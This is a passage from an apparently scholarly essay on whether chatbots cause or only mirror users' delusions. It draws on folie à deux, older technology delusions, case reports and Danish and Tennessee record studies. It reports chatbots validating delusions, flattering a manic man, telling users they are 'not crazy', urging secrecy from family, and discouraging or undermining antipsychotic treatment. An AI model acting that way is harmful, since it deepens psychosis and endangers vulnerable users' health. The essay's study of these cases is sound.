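The chatbot may still have affected what Chail did next. On 22 December he asked it whether he could go after his target sooner than planned. It reassured him, and he booked a train to Windsor the same day. The psychiatrists who gave evidence disagreed about whether he was psychotic. Dr Brown, who thought he was, said that the chatbot might have encouraged him and that loneliness and depression had left him especially open to its encouragement. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, thought he was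 not psychotic but said that the chatbot may have reinforced his intentions.

The Replika chatbot may also have helped to stop Chail. On 11 December, when he said that he would probably die, it replied that his purpose was to live. He later told police that he remembered this inside the castle grounds and gave himself up because of it, and Hilliard accepted that explanation. A mirror would have reflected his wish to die. The chatbot's good reply came from the chatbot itself and seems to have changed what he did, which makes it the best evidence from Chail's case against the content claim.

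Osler concedes a point that helps the mirror argument, which is that a chatbot knows little about a user's life beyond what the user types, so it has to rely on the user's account. When she asked Claude how to recover a huge inheritance that her mother was hiding in a Swiss vault, it accepted the story and offered advice. She therefore doubts that better fact-checking will solve the problem. A volunteer on a telephone helpline couldn't verify the story either, but might ask how she knew about the vault.

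### Shared delusion between people

The French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret named *folie à deux* in 1877. In their description, summarised in *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age*, the primary partner is mentally ill, dominant and the more intelligent of the two. The secondary partner is sane until the primary passes on the delusion. The two live closely together, cut off from others, and the secondary recovers quickly once separated from the primary. Lasègue and Falret thought the secondary was "absurdly credulous" rather than truly psychotic, according to *Crime and Folie À Deux* (2018).

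In 1942 the psychiatrist Alexander Gralnick reviewed 103 cases and divided them into four subtypes, which *Insights into the Medical Evaluation of Ekbom Syndrome* defines briefly:

- *Folie imposée* (imposed) is the pattern that Lasègue and Falret described. eMedicine's *Shared Psychotic Disorder* adds that the recipient's delusions disappear after separation.
- In *folie simultanée* (simultaneous), two closely connected people, often both already anxious or in despair, develop the same symptoms at the same time.
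- In *folie communiquée* (communicated), the second person takes on the delusion only after resisting it for a long time.
- In *folie induite* (induced), someone who is already deluded acquires further delusions from another deluded person.

The imposed subtype fits the rival view, because a healthy person becomes deluded through a partner's influence. In the simultaneous subtype, which fits the mirror argument, both partners were already disposed to the delusion, so their agreement doesn't show that either persuaded the other. A defender of the mirror argument could say that the user was disposed to delusion and the chatbot to agreement before they interacted. But the company that trained the chatbot gave it that disposition, which makes this defense awkward for the mirror argument.

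The induced subtype may best fit users who were clearly ill before they used the chatbot, such as the Californian with bipolar disorder who is suing OpenAI.

The findings of later reviews are closer to the mirror argument. *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux* (Arnone, Patel and Tan, 2006) compared 42 cases published from 1993 to 2005 with an earlier review of 61 cases published from 1942 to 1993. It found that many secondary partners were less healthy than Lasègue and Falret had supposed.

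| Reported in the cases | 1942–1993 | 1993–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair socially isolated | 84% | 64% |
| Secondary partner had another psychiatric diagnosis | 89% | 29% |
| Secondary partner had a family history of mental illness | 54% | 29% |

The fall from 89% to 29% is so steep that it probably reflects changes in how doctors described their cases. Still, Arnone and colleagues suggest that closeness to the primary may only trigger an illness in people "who would have developed a psychiatric disorder anyway". This is the causal claim of the mirror argument, made about human partners 16 years before ChatGPT. Their evidence does not establish it. A family history of mental illness shows that someone was vulnerable, but most vulnerable people never become psychotic. About half the pairs were couples, but many were blood relatives, who would be expected to share a family history.

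A case from Kerala, India, shows how hard it can be to tell the subtypes apart. *Folie à deux* (Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2005) describes a woman with schizophrenia who thought her neighbours were using black magic to kill her and her son. She kept him indoors and made him break off contact with the neighbours, and in time he came to believe it too. Doctors put mother and son in separate wards and gave him no drugs for nearly a week, to find out whether his illness was imposed or simultaneous. He got worse, so they gave him antipsychotics, and he recovered fully within a month. He then went to live with his uncle and was still well ten months later.

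Separation failed, but it was tried for only a week, after four years of illness. Kumar and colleagues suspect that shared genetic risk may have contributed, but still think the mother imposed her delusions on him. They also point out that most people who live with a deluded relative never adopt the delusion, just as most people who use chatbots never become deluded.

No one knows how often separation cures the secondary partner. In the later set of cases that Arnone and colleagues reviewed, doctors relied on separation alone for 8 of the 42 secondary partners and combined it with medication for 13, but these figures don't show how many recovered. A doctor who prescribes antipsychotics on the first day will never learn whether separation alone would have been enough. The cases are also few and were selected because they were strange. *A typical shared psychotic disorder* reports 242 cases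 published between 1877 and 2005, and *Folie à deux* (Marotte and Dantin, 2026) finds that most of the literature still consists of case studies.

The DSM-IV listed *folie à deux* as "shared psychotic disorder", but the DSM-5 has no separate entry for it, and Nielsen and Osler note that it is no longer in the ICD-11 either. According to a summary published by EPFL, a Swiss university, doctors should now diagnose such patients with delusional disorder. That diagnosis depends on the patient's own state of mind and doesn't specify where the belief came from. The change weakens any argument that treats *folie à deux* as settled psychiatry and the chatbot as another example of it, though it doesn't show that people never pass on delusions.

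### Which partner is the chatbot?

The chatbot most obviously fits the primary role, because it writes with authority on almost any subject and is available all night. Augustin and colleagues mention reports of chatbots advising users to see less of their family and friends, which is close to what the mother in Kerala did to her son.

But a primary partner has a delusion first and sticks to it. A chatbot has no delusion to pass on, and Dohnány and colleagues note that chatbots give up their positions too easily when users push back. A user who dislikes the replies can also open a new conversation, which the son could not do. For reasons like these, Augustin and colleagues accept *folie à deux* only as a metaphor. Lasègue and Falret distinguished the "insanity" of the primary from the "absurdity" of the secondary, and Nielsen and Osler object that the chatbot isn't insane and the user isn't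 merely absurd.

In many conversations the chatbot looks more like the secondary partner, since it is passive, accommodating and very credulous. The user would then be the primary, which seems to fit the mirror argument. But secondary partners can also do harm. Kumar and colleagues use criteria that require the partners to support each other's delusions, and also describe dominant partners who need a submissive companion. If a man believes the neighbours are poisoning the well and his wife agrees, he has lost the person best placed to talk him out of it.

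The roles can also change during a conversation. Soelberg was the primary partner when he brought his suspicions to ChatGPT. He was the secondary partner when ChatGPT supplied the idea of the demonic sigil.

A chatbot can contribute to a delusion even though it believes nothing, just as horoscopes have led people to postpone weddings. Its lack of beliefs matters more for blame, because nobody can sensibly blame a program. If the chatbot's contribution was wrongful, the fault lies with whoever made it or used it.

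Isolation also differs. In *folie à deux*, two people are cut off from everyone else and usually look isolated. A chatbot user may be just as cut off but feel that he has company. Nielsen and Osler call the possible result "existential drift", in which the user still feels rooted in a world he shares with others while his world becomes more and more private. They attribute this to a lack of friction, since a chatbot has no view of its own and so can't resist the user's view as another person sometimes would. I think this is the most useful point in the comparison, and it holds even if the chatbot fits neither role.

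### What should happen when chatbot use stops

The subtypes differ in what should happen when the user gives up the chatbot. If the delusion was imposed, it should fade within days or weeks without medication, and may return if the user starts using the chatbot again. If the user was going to become deluded anyway, as in the simultaneous subtype, the delusion should continue, perhaps with a new subject. If the chatbot only added to an existing delusion, the additions might fade and leave the original.

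The cases Stephan Taylor has heard of, in which delusions faded after someone took the chatbot away, fit the imposed pattern. But Nielsen and Osler suspect that many of the publicised cases are acute and transient psychosis, an illness that comes on suddenly without any apparent trigger and clears up within days or weeks. Someone with that illness would recover soon after giving up ChatGPT even if it had not been sustaining the delusions, so a quick recovery is only weak evidence that it was.

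A delusion that persists after the user stops talking to the chatbot doesn't clear the chatbot either, since the chatbot could have started a delusion that then continues without it. The separation may also be incomplete, because a user who closes his account may still have the transcripts, and Osler suggests that a written conversation can serve as proof that someone else endorsed the belief. A cleaner test would replace the agreeable chatbot with one that argues and keep everything else the same, including the hours of use.

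Chail's detention was an accidental version of the separation test. After his arrest he spent weeks in secure hospitals, presumably without Replika. He had told doctors that he also saw three male figures, and that since childhood he had heard a female voice, which he believed was Sarai's. By early February the three men had gone, before he had taken any antipsychotic medication. Sarai remained until after he began taking olanzapine in March. By then his illness could evidently sustain her without the app, as one would expect if the mirror argument were right, but she was also the only figure who had been answering his messages, and she lasted longer than the others.

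## Delusions about radio, television and the internet before chatbots

Chail thought the voice he heard belonged to a chatbot. Earlier patients blamed magnets, radio, satellites and the internet for what they heard and felt. Defenders of the mirror argument cite this history, reasoning that few people think radio drives anyone mad, so ChatGPT may be only the latest technology to appear in delusions. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) write in *The Dynamics of Delusion* that television and radio shaped the content of delusions "without necessarily causing them".

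The *content* of a delusion is what it is about. Its *cause* is whatever made the person deluded. A separate question is what made the delusion firmer or longer-lasting. Suppose a man with schizophrenia believes Instagram is sending him messages, but would have believed the same about the radio in 1950. Instagram has changed the content of his delusion. It may also have made him ill sooner, surer of the belief or slower to recover, but we cannot tell this from a list of what patients' delusions are about.

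### Machines that existed only in the delusion

Bethlem Hospital in London admitted James Tilly Matthews in January 1797. He came to believe that a gang of seven near London Wall was using a machine called the "air loom" to act on his mind and body. John Haslam, the hospital's apothecary, described the delusion in *Illustrations of Madness* (1810). Matthews said the gang could lift an idea into his brain so that it floated there for hours like a kite, or crush him with magnetic fluid, which they called "lobster-cracking".

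In *Being a Psycho-Machine*, Fuchs traces the parts of the air loom to the textile mills and gas chemistry of the time. He notes that before the industrial age, patients had blamed similar experiences on magic or the devil. Matthews's machine drew its parts from real technology, but that technology never replied to him. He found an "exact likeness" of the machine's glass cylinders in an encyclopedia, but he couldn't ask it whether he was right. The gang talked to him through what he called "brain-sayings", but only inside the delusion. They weren't agreeable either, and one of them, Sir Archy, kept telling him that he was mistaken.

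A real person may have contributed more than any machine to Matthews's delusion, the oldest case of a delusion about technology. Matthews said that he first heard of talking with the brain in a French prison, where a fellow prisoner named Chavanay asked if he knew the art and said it worked with a magnet. Haslam recorded this more than ten years later, when Matthews was still deluded, so it may not be true.

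Matthews seems to have been suspicious before he had any delusion about machinery. Fuchs points to a letter of December 1796 in which Matthews accused England's political enemies of secret "machinations". In *The Origin of the Influencing Machine in Schizophrenia* (1919), the Viennese psychoanalyst Victor Tausk argued that this order was typical. Patients first notice strange changes in their bodies, thoughts and feelings, then blame an enemy, and some finally conclude that the enemy has a machine, which they try to explain with the technology they know. Many patients have the same complaints but never mention a machine.

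If Tausk was right, patients came to believe in the influencing machine late, as an explanation for an illness already under way. The mirror argument depends on that order. But Tausk admitted that he had pieced the sequence together from several patients and had never followed all of it in one. Influencing machines also did not exist, so his patients could not have used one before falling ill, whereas some chatbot users spent weeks talking to a chatbot before anybody noticed a delusion. Their illness may still have come first, but we would have to establish that from their own histories rather than from Tausk's cases.

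### Radio, television and *The Truman Show*

*Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews two studies of old hospital records. A Slovenian study of 120 patients from 1881 to 2000 found that delusions of influence, in which people believe an outside force controls their mind or body, became more common after radio and television arrived. In an American hospital, delusions about radio, television, telephones and radar increased between 1913 and 1999. *‘The algorithm is hacked’* (Burns, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that patients at the American hospital also had delusions about syphilis in the early 1900s, Germans during the Second World War and Communists during the Cold War. The Cold War is not considered a cause of schizophrenia, even though it influenced what patients' delusions were about.

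These studies are good evidence that the content of delusions changes with the times. They can't show whether radio made anyone ill, because the records cover only people who were already patients. A technology could double the number of people with delusions and leave the share with each theme unchanged.

The Slovenian result is also a slight problem for the mirror argument, because a type of delusion became more common, not just a subject. Psychiatrists often call the type, such as persecutory or grandiose, the form of a delusion, and they usually expect form to stay much the same while content changes. Bokhari and colleagues also warn that researchers can count any new gadget in a delusion as support for the whole theory. A proper test would require predicting in advance which themes will appear and disappear with which technologies, and they found no study that had tried this.

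A radio station sends the same words to every listener, so a patient who hears a personal message has to add it himself. Much the same is true of *The Truman Show*, a 1998 film about a man who doesn't know that his whole life is a television programme. In 2012, Joel Gold and Ian Gold described five patients who thought they were in his position and mentioned the film. It gave them a complete plot, with a part for everyone they met, but they couldn't ask it whether they were really being filmed.

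### Delusions about the internet

In 1997 doctors described a man who believed that a neighbour was publishing his personal information online and that the internet controlled his life. More cases followed, and psychiatrists began to argue about whether the internet changed only the surface of a delusion or had deeper effects. *‘Internet Delusions’* (Bell, Grech and colleagues, 2005) examined this question through four cases. Some patients attributed strange experiences, such as hearing voices, to the internet, and some thought that their persecutors were reaching them through it.

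According to Mind Hacks' *Internet delusions* (2005), one of the four had begun to have paranoid thoughts and used a search engine to investigate an ingredient on a chewing gum packet. A search engine does respond to the user, but with pages that other people wrote for a general audience. Bell's group also described a patient and clinician who went online together to test the delusion's predictions and found evidence against it. This result is encouraging, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that technology affects only the content of delusions. Looking things up can presumably strengthen a delusion too.

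Some evidence from this period favours the mirror argument. Bokhari and colleagues report that patients who were unfamiliar with computers still had delusions about the internet, so a technology can feature in a delusion just because it is well known. The same is true of chatbots. But most of the disputed cases involve something a chatbot said to its user, such as giving them a title like "spark bearer".

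The largest recent study is the one by Burns and colleagues, who read the medical records of 228 adults in a day programme for psychotic disorders at the University of California, Los Angeles. The patients had enrolled between December 2016 and May 2024. Three researchers coded each delusion by type and noted any mention of new technology. Of the 201 patients with delusions, 104 (51.7%) mentioned it:

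- Forty believed that someone had hacked their phone, computer or Wi-Fi.
- About a quarter of the 104 brought in social media, most often Instagram.
- Twenty-one believed in hidden cameras, microphones or other devices.
- Eleven had some version of the Truman Show delusion.

The odds that a patient had a technology delusion rose by about 15% with each later year of admission, a rate that would roughly triple the odds over eight years. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 31% a year. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that staff may have become more likely to ask about technology over time. The article also reports 104 patients with technology delusions in its text but only 77 in its table of patient characteristics, without explaining the difference.

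None of this concerns how people first become psychotic, since 94% of the patients had been in a psychiatric hospital before. But some of what they told their doctors suggests that social media affected their symptoms as well as the content of their delusions. One patient became frightened when the Twitter app changed its name to X. Several said that disturbing thoughts got worse when they checked social media, and one described her mind going on "overdrive". These are only patients' impressions, but they are a problem for anyone who, like David Sacks, compares the alarm about chatbots to a moral panic over social media and assumes that social media was harmless. In UCLA Health's *Social media reinforces delusions. It’s making schizophrenia harder to treat*, a psychiatrist describes patients who did things they otherwise would not have done because of online conspiracy theories.

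Another patient thought that Instagram was "responding to her thoughts in real time". Instagram can't read thoughts, but it does adjust what it shows people based on what they look at, so her belief was less wrong than the same belief about a radio would have been. Instagram doesn't discuss people's beliefs with them or tell them that those beliefs are true.

### Communities that confirm delusions

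In *‘Mind Control’ Experiences on the Internet*, Bell, Maiden and colleagues (2006) collected ten personal websites whose owners wrote that someone was controlling their minds. One blamed the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and another blamed the Dutch government and its network of transmitters. Three psychiatrists who did not know the purpose of the study read these accounts along with thirty others about cancer, depression and being stalked. All three judged all ten mind-control accounts to be delusional.

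Bell and colleagues then mapped the links from these sites. Sites in the resulting network were on average about 1.6 links apart, compared with 4.5 in a random network of the same size, and the pattern was closer to that of real social groups such as a karate club. The owners also tended to cite the same evidence, including the CIA's MKULTRA experiments and a paper on how people hear electromagnetic energy. They probably picked up the evidence from one another, because they disagreed about who was to blame.

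Part of the closeness may come from the method, since the researchers found some of the accounts by following links. The links show that people were in contact but not whether contact made anyone more deluded. Seven of the ten owners mentioned dealings with psychiatric services, so some may well have been ill before they made contact with the others.

The study challenged the DSM's exemption for beliefs that a person's subculture accepts. Taken literally, the exemption would let a deluded person "cure" himself by finding others online who agree with him. Nobody thinks he would really be better, and he might be worse. James Brad McConville, a forensic psychiatrist at Tulane University, worries about online material on "gangstalking", the supposed harassment of one person by an organised group of strangers. In Tulane's *Internet diagnoses interfere with treatment, says forensic psychiatrist*,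 he calls such material "potentially destructive" for especially susceptible people.

A case from West Bengal comes closer to showing that online contact can spread a delusion. *Shared psychotic disorder in the digital age* describes three young men in different cities who played in the same online gaming guild every day for three years. One had severe paranoia, slept badly and believed that he was under digital surveillance. The other two came to share his beliefs through online contact alone. A single case series can't rule out that all three would have developed psychosis anyway. But it suggests that people don't have to live together to share a delusion, which removes one objection to comparing chatbots with *folie à deux*.

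Members of a mind-control community could confirm a member's belief that mind control was real, but they had little basis for confirming that the member's mother was part of the plot, since they had never met her. ChatGPT also had no firsthand knowledge of Soelberg's mother, but it reportedly suggested that she was protecting a surveillance asset.

### Which features of chatbots are new

In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, the psychologists Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson conclude that the chatbot cases are "not new in principle" and that the clinical problem stays the same when the medium changes. Their view resembles the mirror argument, but they don't use it to excuse the makers. "Books and films do not converse", they write, whereas a chatbot built to be agreeable may collude with a delusion, which therapists take care not to do. They want developers to detect signs of psychosis,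 stop blanket affirmation and make chatbots seem less like people. Asking this of makers while accepting that the illness is familiar comes close to denying the duty premise.

Much of what people call new about chatbot delusions is old. Technology has featured in delusions for more than two centuries. Hudon and Stip list constant availability among the distinctive features of chatbots, but websites are also available at any hour. Personalised feeds and online confirmation of delusions also came before ChatGPT. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin considers this the first time that people have created delusions together with technology, as Robarts (2025) reports in *AI psychosis sees users 'co-creating delusions with technology'*. That may be true, but the men in West Bengal had already used technology to create a delusion with one another.

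The differences are easier to see side by side:

| | Replies to the person's own belief | Speed | No one else present | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, television, film | No | – | – | – |
| Search engine | With pages written for anyone | Instant | Yes | Depends on the search |
| Social media feed | Reacts to clicks, not arguments | Instant | Often | Never states any |
| Mind-control community | Yes | When members are online | Seldom | On the general idea |
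| Partner in a shared delusion | Yes | When awake | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot | Yes | Instant | Yes | Often |

No earlier technology in the table offered private, immediate agreement tailored to one person's belief. A human partner could already offer this, but now a company supplies it to hundreds of millions of people and can change how readily its product agrees. Augustin and colleagues leave open whether this is a new mechanism or only a more intense form of an old one.

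The history therefore only weakly supports the causal claim. Radio could not agree with its listeners, so even if it never made anyone worse, that would tell us little about a chatbot, which can agree with its users. Online communities and deluded partners are better precedents. There is more reason to suspect that they cause harm, though little proof. The history does give the mirror side a reason to be careful with individual cases. ChatGPT's presence in a man's delusion doesn't show that it contributed, since a man who believes that ChatGPT is spying on him may never have used it.

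## What case reports and hospital records show about who was ill beforehand

To judge whether ChatGPT contributed to a man's delusion, we need to know what he was like before he used it. Journalists mostly depend on his relatives for this. Psychiatrists take a history, look for physical causes and see what happens when he stops using the chatbot, so their reports are a better test of the claim that he would have become deluded anyway.

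David Sacks's phrase "pre-existing problems" covers people who have been psychotic before, people who have had depression or anxiety but never psychosis, and people who have had no illness, only something that raises the risk of one, such as a week of very little sleep. Only an earlier psychosis comes close to showing that the delusion would have developed anyway.

### A manic episode after magic mushrooms

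*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose partner and friend brought him to an emergency department. He had no psychiatric history and no known family history of mental illness. About a week earlier, at a recreational event, he had taken roughly 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, more psilocybin in liquid form, a gram of ketamine, two lines of cocaine and four beers. He then slept about five hours in total over six nights. He talked fast, befriended strangers, and believed his brain had been rewired and perfected and that someone should study its link with AI. He also had gambling debts and stress at work, and had lost a parent a few years before.

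He spent much of that week talking to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for what he called "post-psychedelic integration". The transcript he later gave to Shah and Morrin begins after he took the drugs and ends with him in the emergency department, waiting for doctors to detain him. He first asked about mushrooms, and later asked whether he had "completed life", whether he had created a parallel universe and whether he could become a billionaire. ChatGPT told him that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment" and had "a billion-pound brain". It also told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed", and gave him branding advice for spreading his revelations.

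Some of the chatbot's replies were more careful, advising him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But when he asked what mania was, it answered that "Mania usually comes with a loss of insight" and treated his question as a sign of strength. By that reasoning, nobody who wonders whether they are manic can be manic. It also insisted that he was using technology as a mirror, and he repeated this to his doctors.

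Nothing in the transcript shows that he asked for this kind of support, although he may have done so in another chat that Shah and Morrin have not seen.

The doctors prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic. ChatGPT discouraged him from taking it, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused. The doctors then detained him under the Mental Health Act. On the ward he accepted olanzapine, and his care plan included the words "no ChatGPT". Within two weeks he was sleeping normally and was less grandiose. He later spent six weeks in a private unit, where he was mildly manic at first and refused olanzapine again. The staff judged him capable of making that decision, and he recovered without it.

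Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause, and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. They are surely right about how the episode began, since a man who has taken that much psilocybin and hardly slept for a week can become manic without ChatGPT. To that extent, the case supports the causal claim.

It is less clear that the episode would have run the same course. A manic patient who asks what mania is may be close to accepting that he has it, and ChatGPT gave him reasons not to. But the delay in treatment was probably short, since he took olanzapine on the ward. He also refused it again after agreeing to restrict his chatbot use, so perhaps he just didn't want it.

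After he recovered, the man gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor or other health professional. He tested only one prompt, without the long conversation around it, so this wasn't a controlled comparison between models. Still, if chatbots only reflected their users, the two models should have given roughly the same answer to the same prompt.

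### Four more patients

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). She took an antidepressant and a stimulant, and had never been psychotic or manic. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she started using GPT-4o, partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

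At first, ChatGPT told her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. She gave it more details about him and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". During another sleepless night, it listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. It also wrote "You're not crazy" and "You're at the edge of something." A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with him. She left after seven days on an antipsychotic and no longer had the delusion.

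Three months later she relapsed, which is good evidence for the causal claim. Her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had lost sleep again, this time because of air travel. ChatGPT had switched her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", but the delusion about her brother came back anyway, largely without the chatbot's encouragement. Both episodes involved stimulants and lost sleep, but only the first involved a flattering chatbot.

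Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports a more coincidental role for chatbots. But they also conclude from the logs before her first admission that the chatbot clearly helped the delusion to form. These findings are compatible, because a delusion is probably easier to fall back into than to develop for the first time. We can't infer from her relapse what would have happened if she had used GPT-5 first.

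Pierre and colleagues suggest that teaching people about AI might help prevent such cases. Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, replies in *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility* (2026) that this patient already had "a firm understanding" of how language models work, and compares the advice to the gambling industry's habit of directing attention to problem gamblers. Jutla does not defend the companies, but told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

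The youngest patient is a 13-year-old girl in London, whose case Aquilina (2026) reports in *Digital Echo Chambers*. Her parents took her to hospital after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, fluctuating confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had a mild fever and a fast pulse, believed that she was broadcasting her thoughts, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Fever and confusion together can point to a physical illness, so the hospital admitted her to a children's ward and ran extensive tests. The tests found no underlying physical disease, though she probably had a virus at the time and had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks.

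When her parents confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had told her, falsely, that someone she liked liked her back. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later said she would "stay up at night for 5 hours speaking to it".

Her manic symptoms cleared over three weeks of treatment at home with olanzapine and a short course of sedatives. About two months after she first came to hospital she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. She had a history of anxiety, depressive symptoms and suicidal thoughts, and a family history of mood disorder. All this suggests that she might well have become manic at some point without a chatbot, though not necessarily at 13. The chatbot may also have contributed just by keeping her awake, whatever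 it told her.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who was psychotic before he began using a chatbot heavily. A school counsellor had treated him for social anxiety. By the time he reached a clinic for first episodes of psychosis, he thought that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission, and he avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. Six weeks of the antipsychotic paliperidone did little for him. Meanwhile, he had gone from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot he called Noah.

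A support worker found that Noah had agreed with the young man that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses, which might explain why the drug wasn't working. The young man's doctors switched him to long-acting injections, which he couldn't skip day by day. They also agreed with him that he would delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and use the chatbot only for short supervised tasks. Over about three months his conviction weakened, and he complained that the chatbot had misled him.

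Palaniyappan and Krishnadas also call this case a "scenario" and a "vignette", so some details may be illustrative. As described, the illness predated Noah, as the mirror argument requires, but Noah probably prolonged it. The patient's recovery closely tracked the injections, which suggests that much of the damage came from the missed doses. A chatbot can do that kind of harm without adding new ideas to the delusion.

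The most awkward case for the mirror argument is a Danish man in his twenties who had no personal or family history of mental illness and used no drugs beyond a little alcohol. While finishing his master's thesis, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. He felt that it knew him. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT affirmed these beliefs, linked his thoughts to events in the news and urged him to keep those thoughts from people who did not understand him. He spent two days wandering the grounds of the Danish parliament until the security service asked him to leave.

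His doctors diagnosed a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms. They injected him once with a sedative against his will and prescribed olanzapine, which he never took. Seven months after leaving hospital he was well and had a full-time job. He thinks the episode would never have happened without ChatGPT, and the doctors who reported the case agree, though they concede they cannot know.

Still, he was under considerable strain. Both his parents had recently learned that they were seriously ill, another close relative was dying, and a foot injury had stopped him from exercising. Having no psychiatric history also doesn't rule out vulnerability, because everyone who develops psychosis has a first episode. Seven months is also a short time to rule out bipolar disorder.

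| Patient | History before heavy chatbot use | Other possible causes | What the chatbot wrote | When chatbot use stopped or fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in his 30s (Shah and Morrin) | None | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine, almost no sleep | Affirmed an "awakening"; discouraged olanzapine | Improved over two weeks, also on olanzapine |
| Woman, 26 (Pierre and colleagues) | Depression, anxiety, ADHD | Stimulant, lost sleep, bereavement | "You're not crazy" | Improved in a week on an antipsychotic; relapsed after resuming use |
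| Girl, 13 (Aquilina) | Anxiety, depressive symptoms, suicidal thoughts | Family history, probable virus, caffeine, no sleep | Suggested supernatural powers | Mania cleared in three weeks on olanzapine; depression followed |
| Man, 19 (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas) | Social anxiety, then psychosis | The existing illness | Encouraged him to skip doses | Improved over three months, also on injections |
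| Danish man in his 20s | None | Illness in the family, thesis | Confirmed his secret mission | Kept using it in hospital; recovered later |

Only one of the five was clearly psychotic before heavy chatbot use began, but all five had another factor that could have contributed.

That will probably be true of every future case as well. Pierre and colleagues list factors that press reports may have missed, including undiagnosed illness, caffeine, recent stress, an interest in the paranormal and a tendency to be impressed by profound-sounding nonsense. These may all matter, but if all of them count as pre-existing problems, nearly everyone has one, and finding one in a patient is very weak evidence that the delusion would have developed anyway.

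The last column of the table is of limited use. In the first four cases, the doctors restricted the chatbot, or the patient used it less, while other treatment was under way, so nobody can tell which helped. Only the Danish man kept using the chatbot and received no antipsychotic. ChatGPT went on confirming his beliefs when he wrote to it from the ward, yet his symptoms seemed to the staff to fade. He later explained that he had still been psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get discharged, so his apparent improvement isn't good evidence that the chatbot wasn't sustaining the delusion.

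### Records from Denmark and Tennessee

Case reports describe patients whom doctors thought worth writing about. Searching the records of a whole hospital system also finds less dramatic cases, and gives the total number of patients, from which a proportion can be calculated.

In the Central Denmark Region, Østergaard and two colleagues searched the notes of all 53,974 people who had contact with the region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings and variants suggested by ChatGPT. These terms appeared in 181 of more than 10 million notes, concerning 126 patients. Two of the three read the notes independently and agreed that 38 patients might have come to harm from using a chatbot. The main problem was delusions in 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five, with smaller numbers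 in other categories. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed good for their mental health, for example to keep them company or to learn about their condition.

Aarhus University's *New research* reports that entries about possible harm became much more common over time, possibly because more patients were using chatbots or because more staff were writing it down. Østergaard concludes that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Everyone in the study was already a psychiatric patient, so it can't show whether chatbots make healthy people ill. It also can't show how many patients came to harm, because nobody asked them systematically about chatbots.

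The second study bears more directly on who was ill beforehand. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, turned to their records after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI. After they had discarded irrelevant matches by hand, 73 patients remained, in three groups:

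- Twenty-eight had used a chatbot in a way that seemed to worsen their psychosis. Bergson and colleagues call this group "AI psychosis".
- Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.
- Seventeen had used a chatbot for something harmless, such as finding recipes.

Of the 28 patients in the "AI psychosis" group, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, and the other 11 had been psychotic before. First episodes were much less common among patients who only had delusions about AI (8 of 28) and among those who had used a chatbot harmlessly (3 of 17). Most of the patients whom a chatbot seemed to make worse therefore had no pre-existing illness, if "pre-existing" means an earlier psychosis.

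Most of them had a history of psychiatric treatment, however. Of the same 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication, 24 had received outpatient treatment and 16 had been hospitalised for psychiatric care. Since only 11 had been psychotic before, at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients must have taken psychiatric medication before their episode, unless the records also counted drugs prescribed during it. They were probably more like Pierre's patient, who had depression and ADHD, than like the Danish student. The high rates of treatment are partly a result of where the researchers looked, since patients in the other two groups had similar histories.

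Two of the researchers also judged what part the chatbot had played for each patient, using a scheme that John Torous helped to devise:

| Role | Meaning | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | Worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Object | Became the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| Catalyst | Set off new symptoms in someone previously healthy | 3 |
| Co-author | Developed a harmful story together with the user | 0 |
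| None of these | | 1 |

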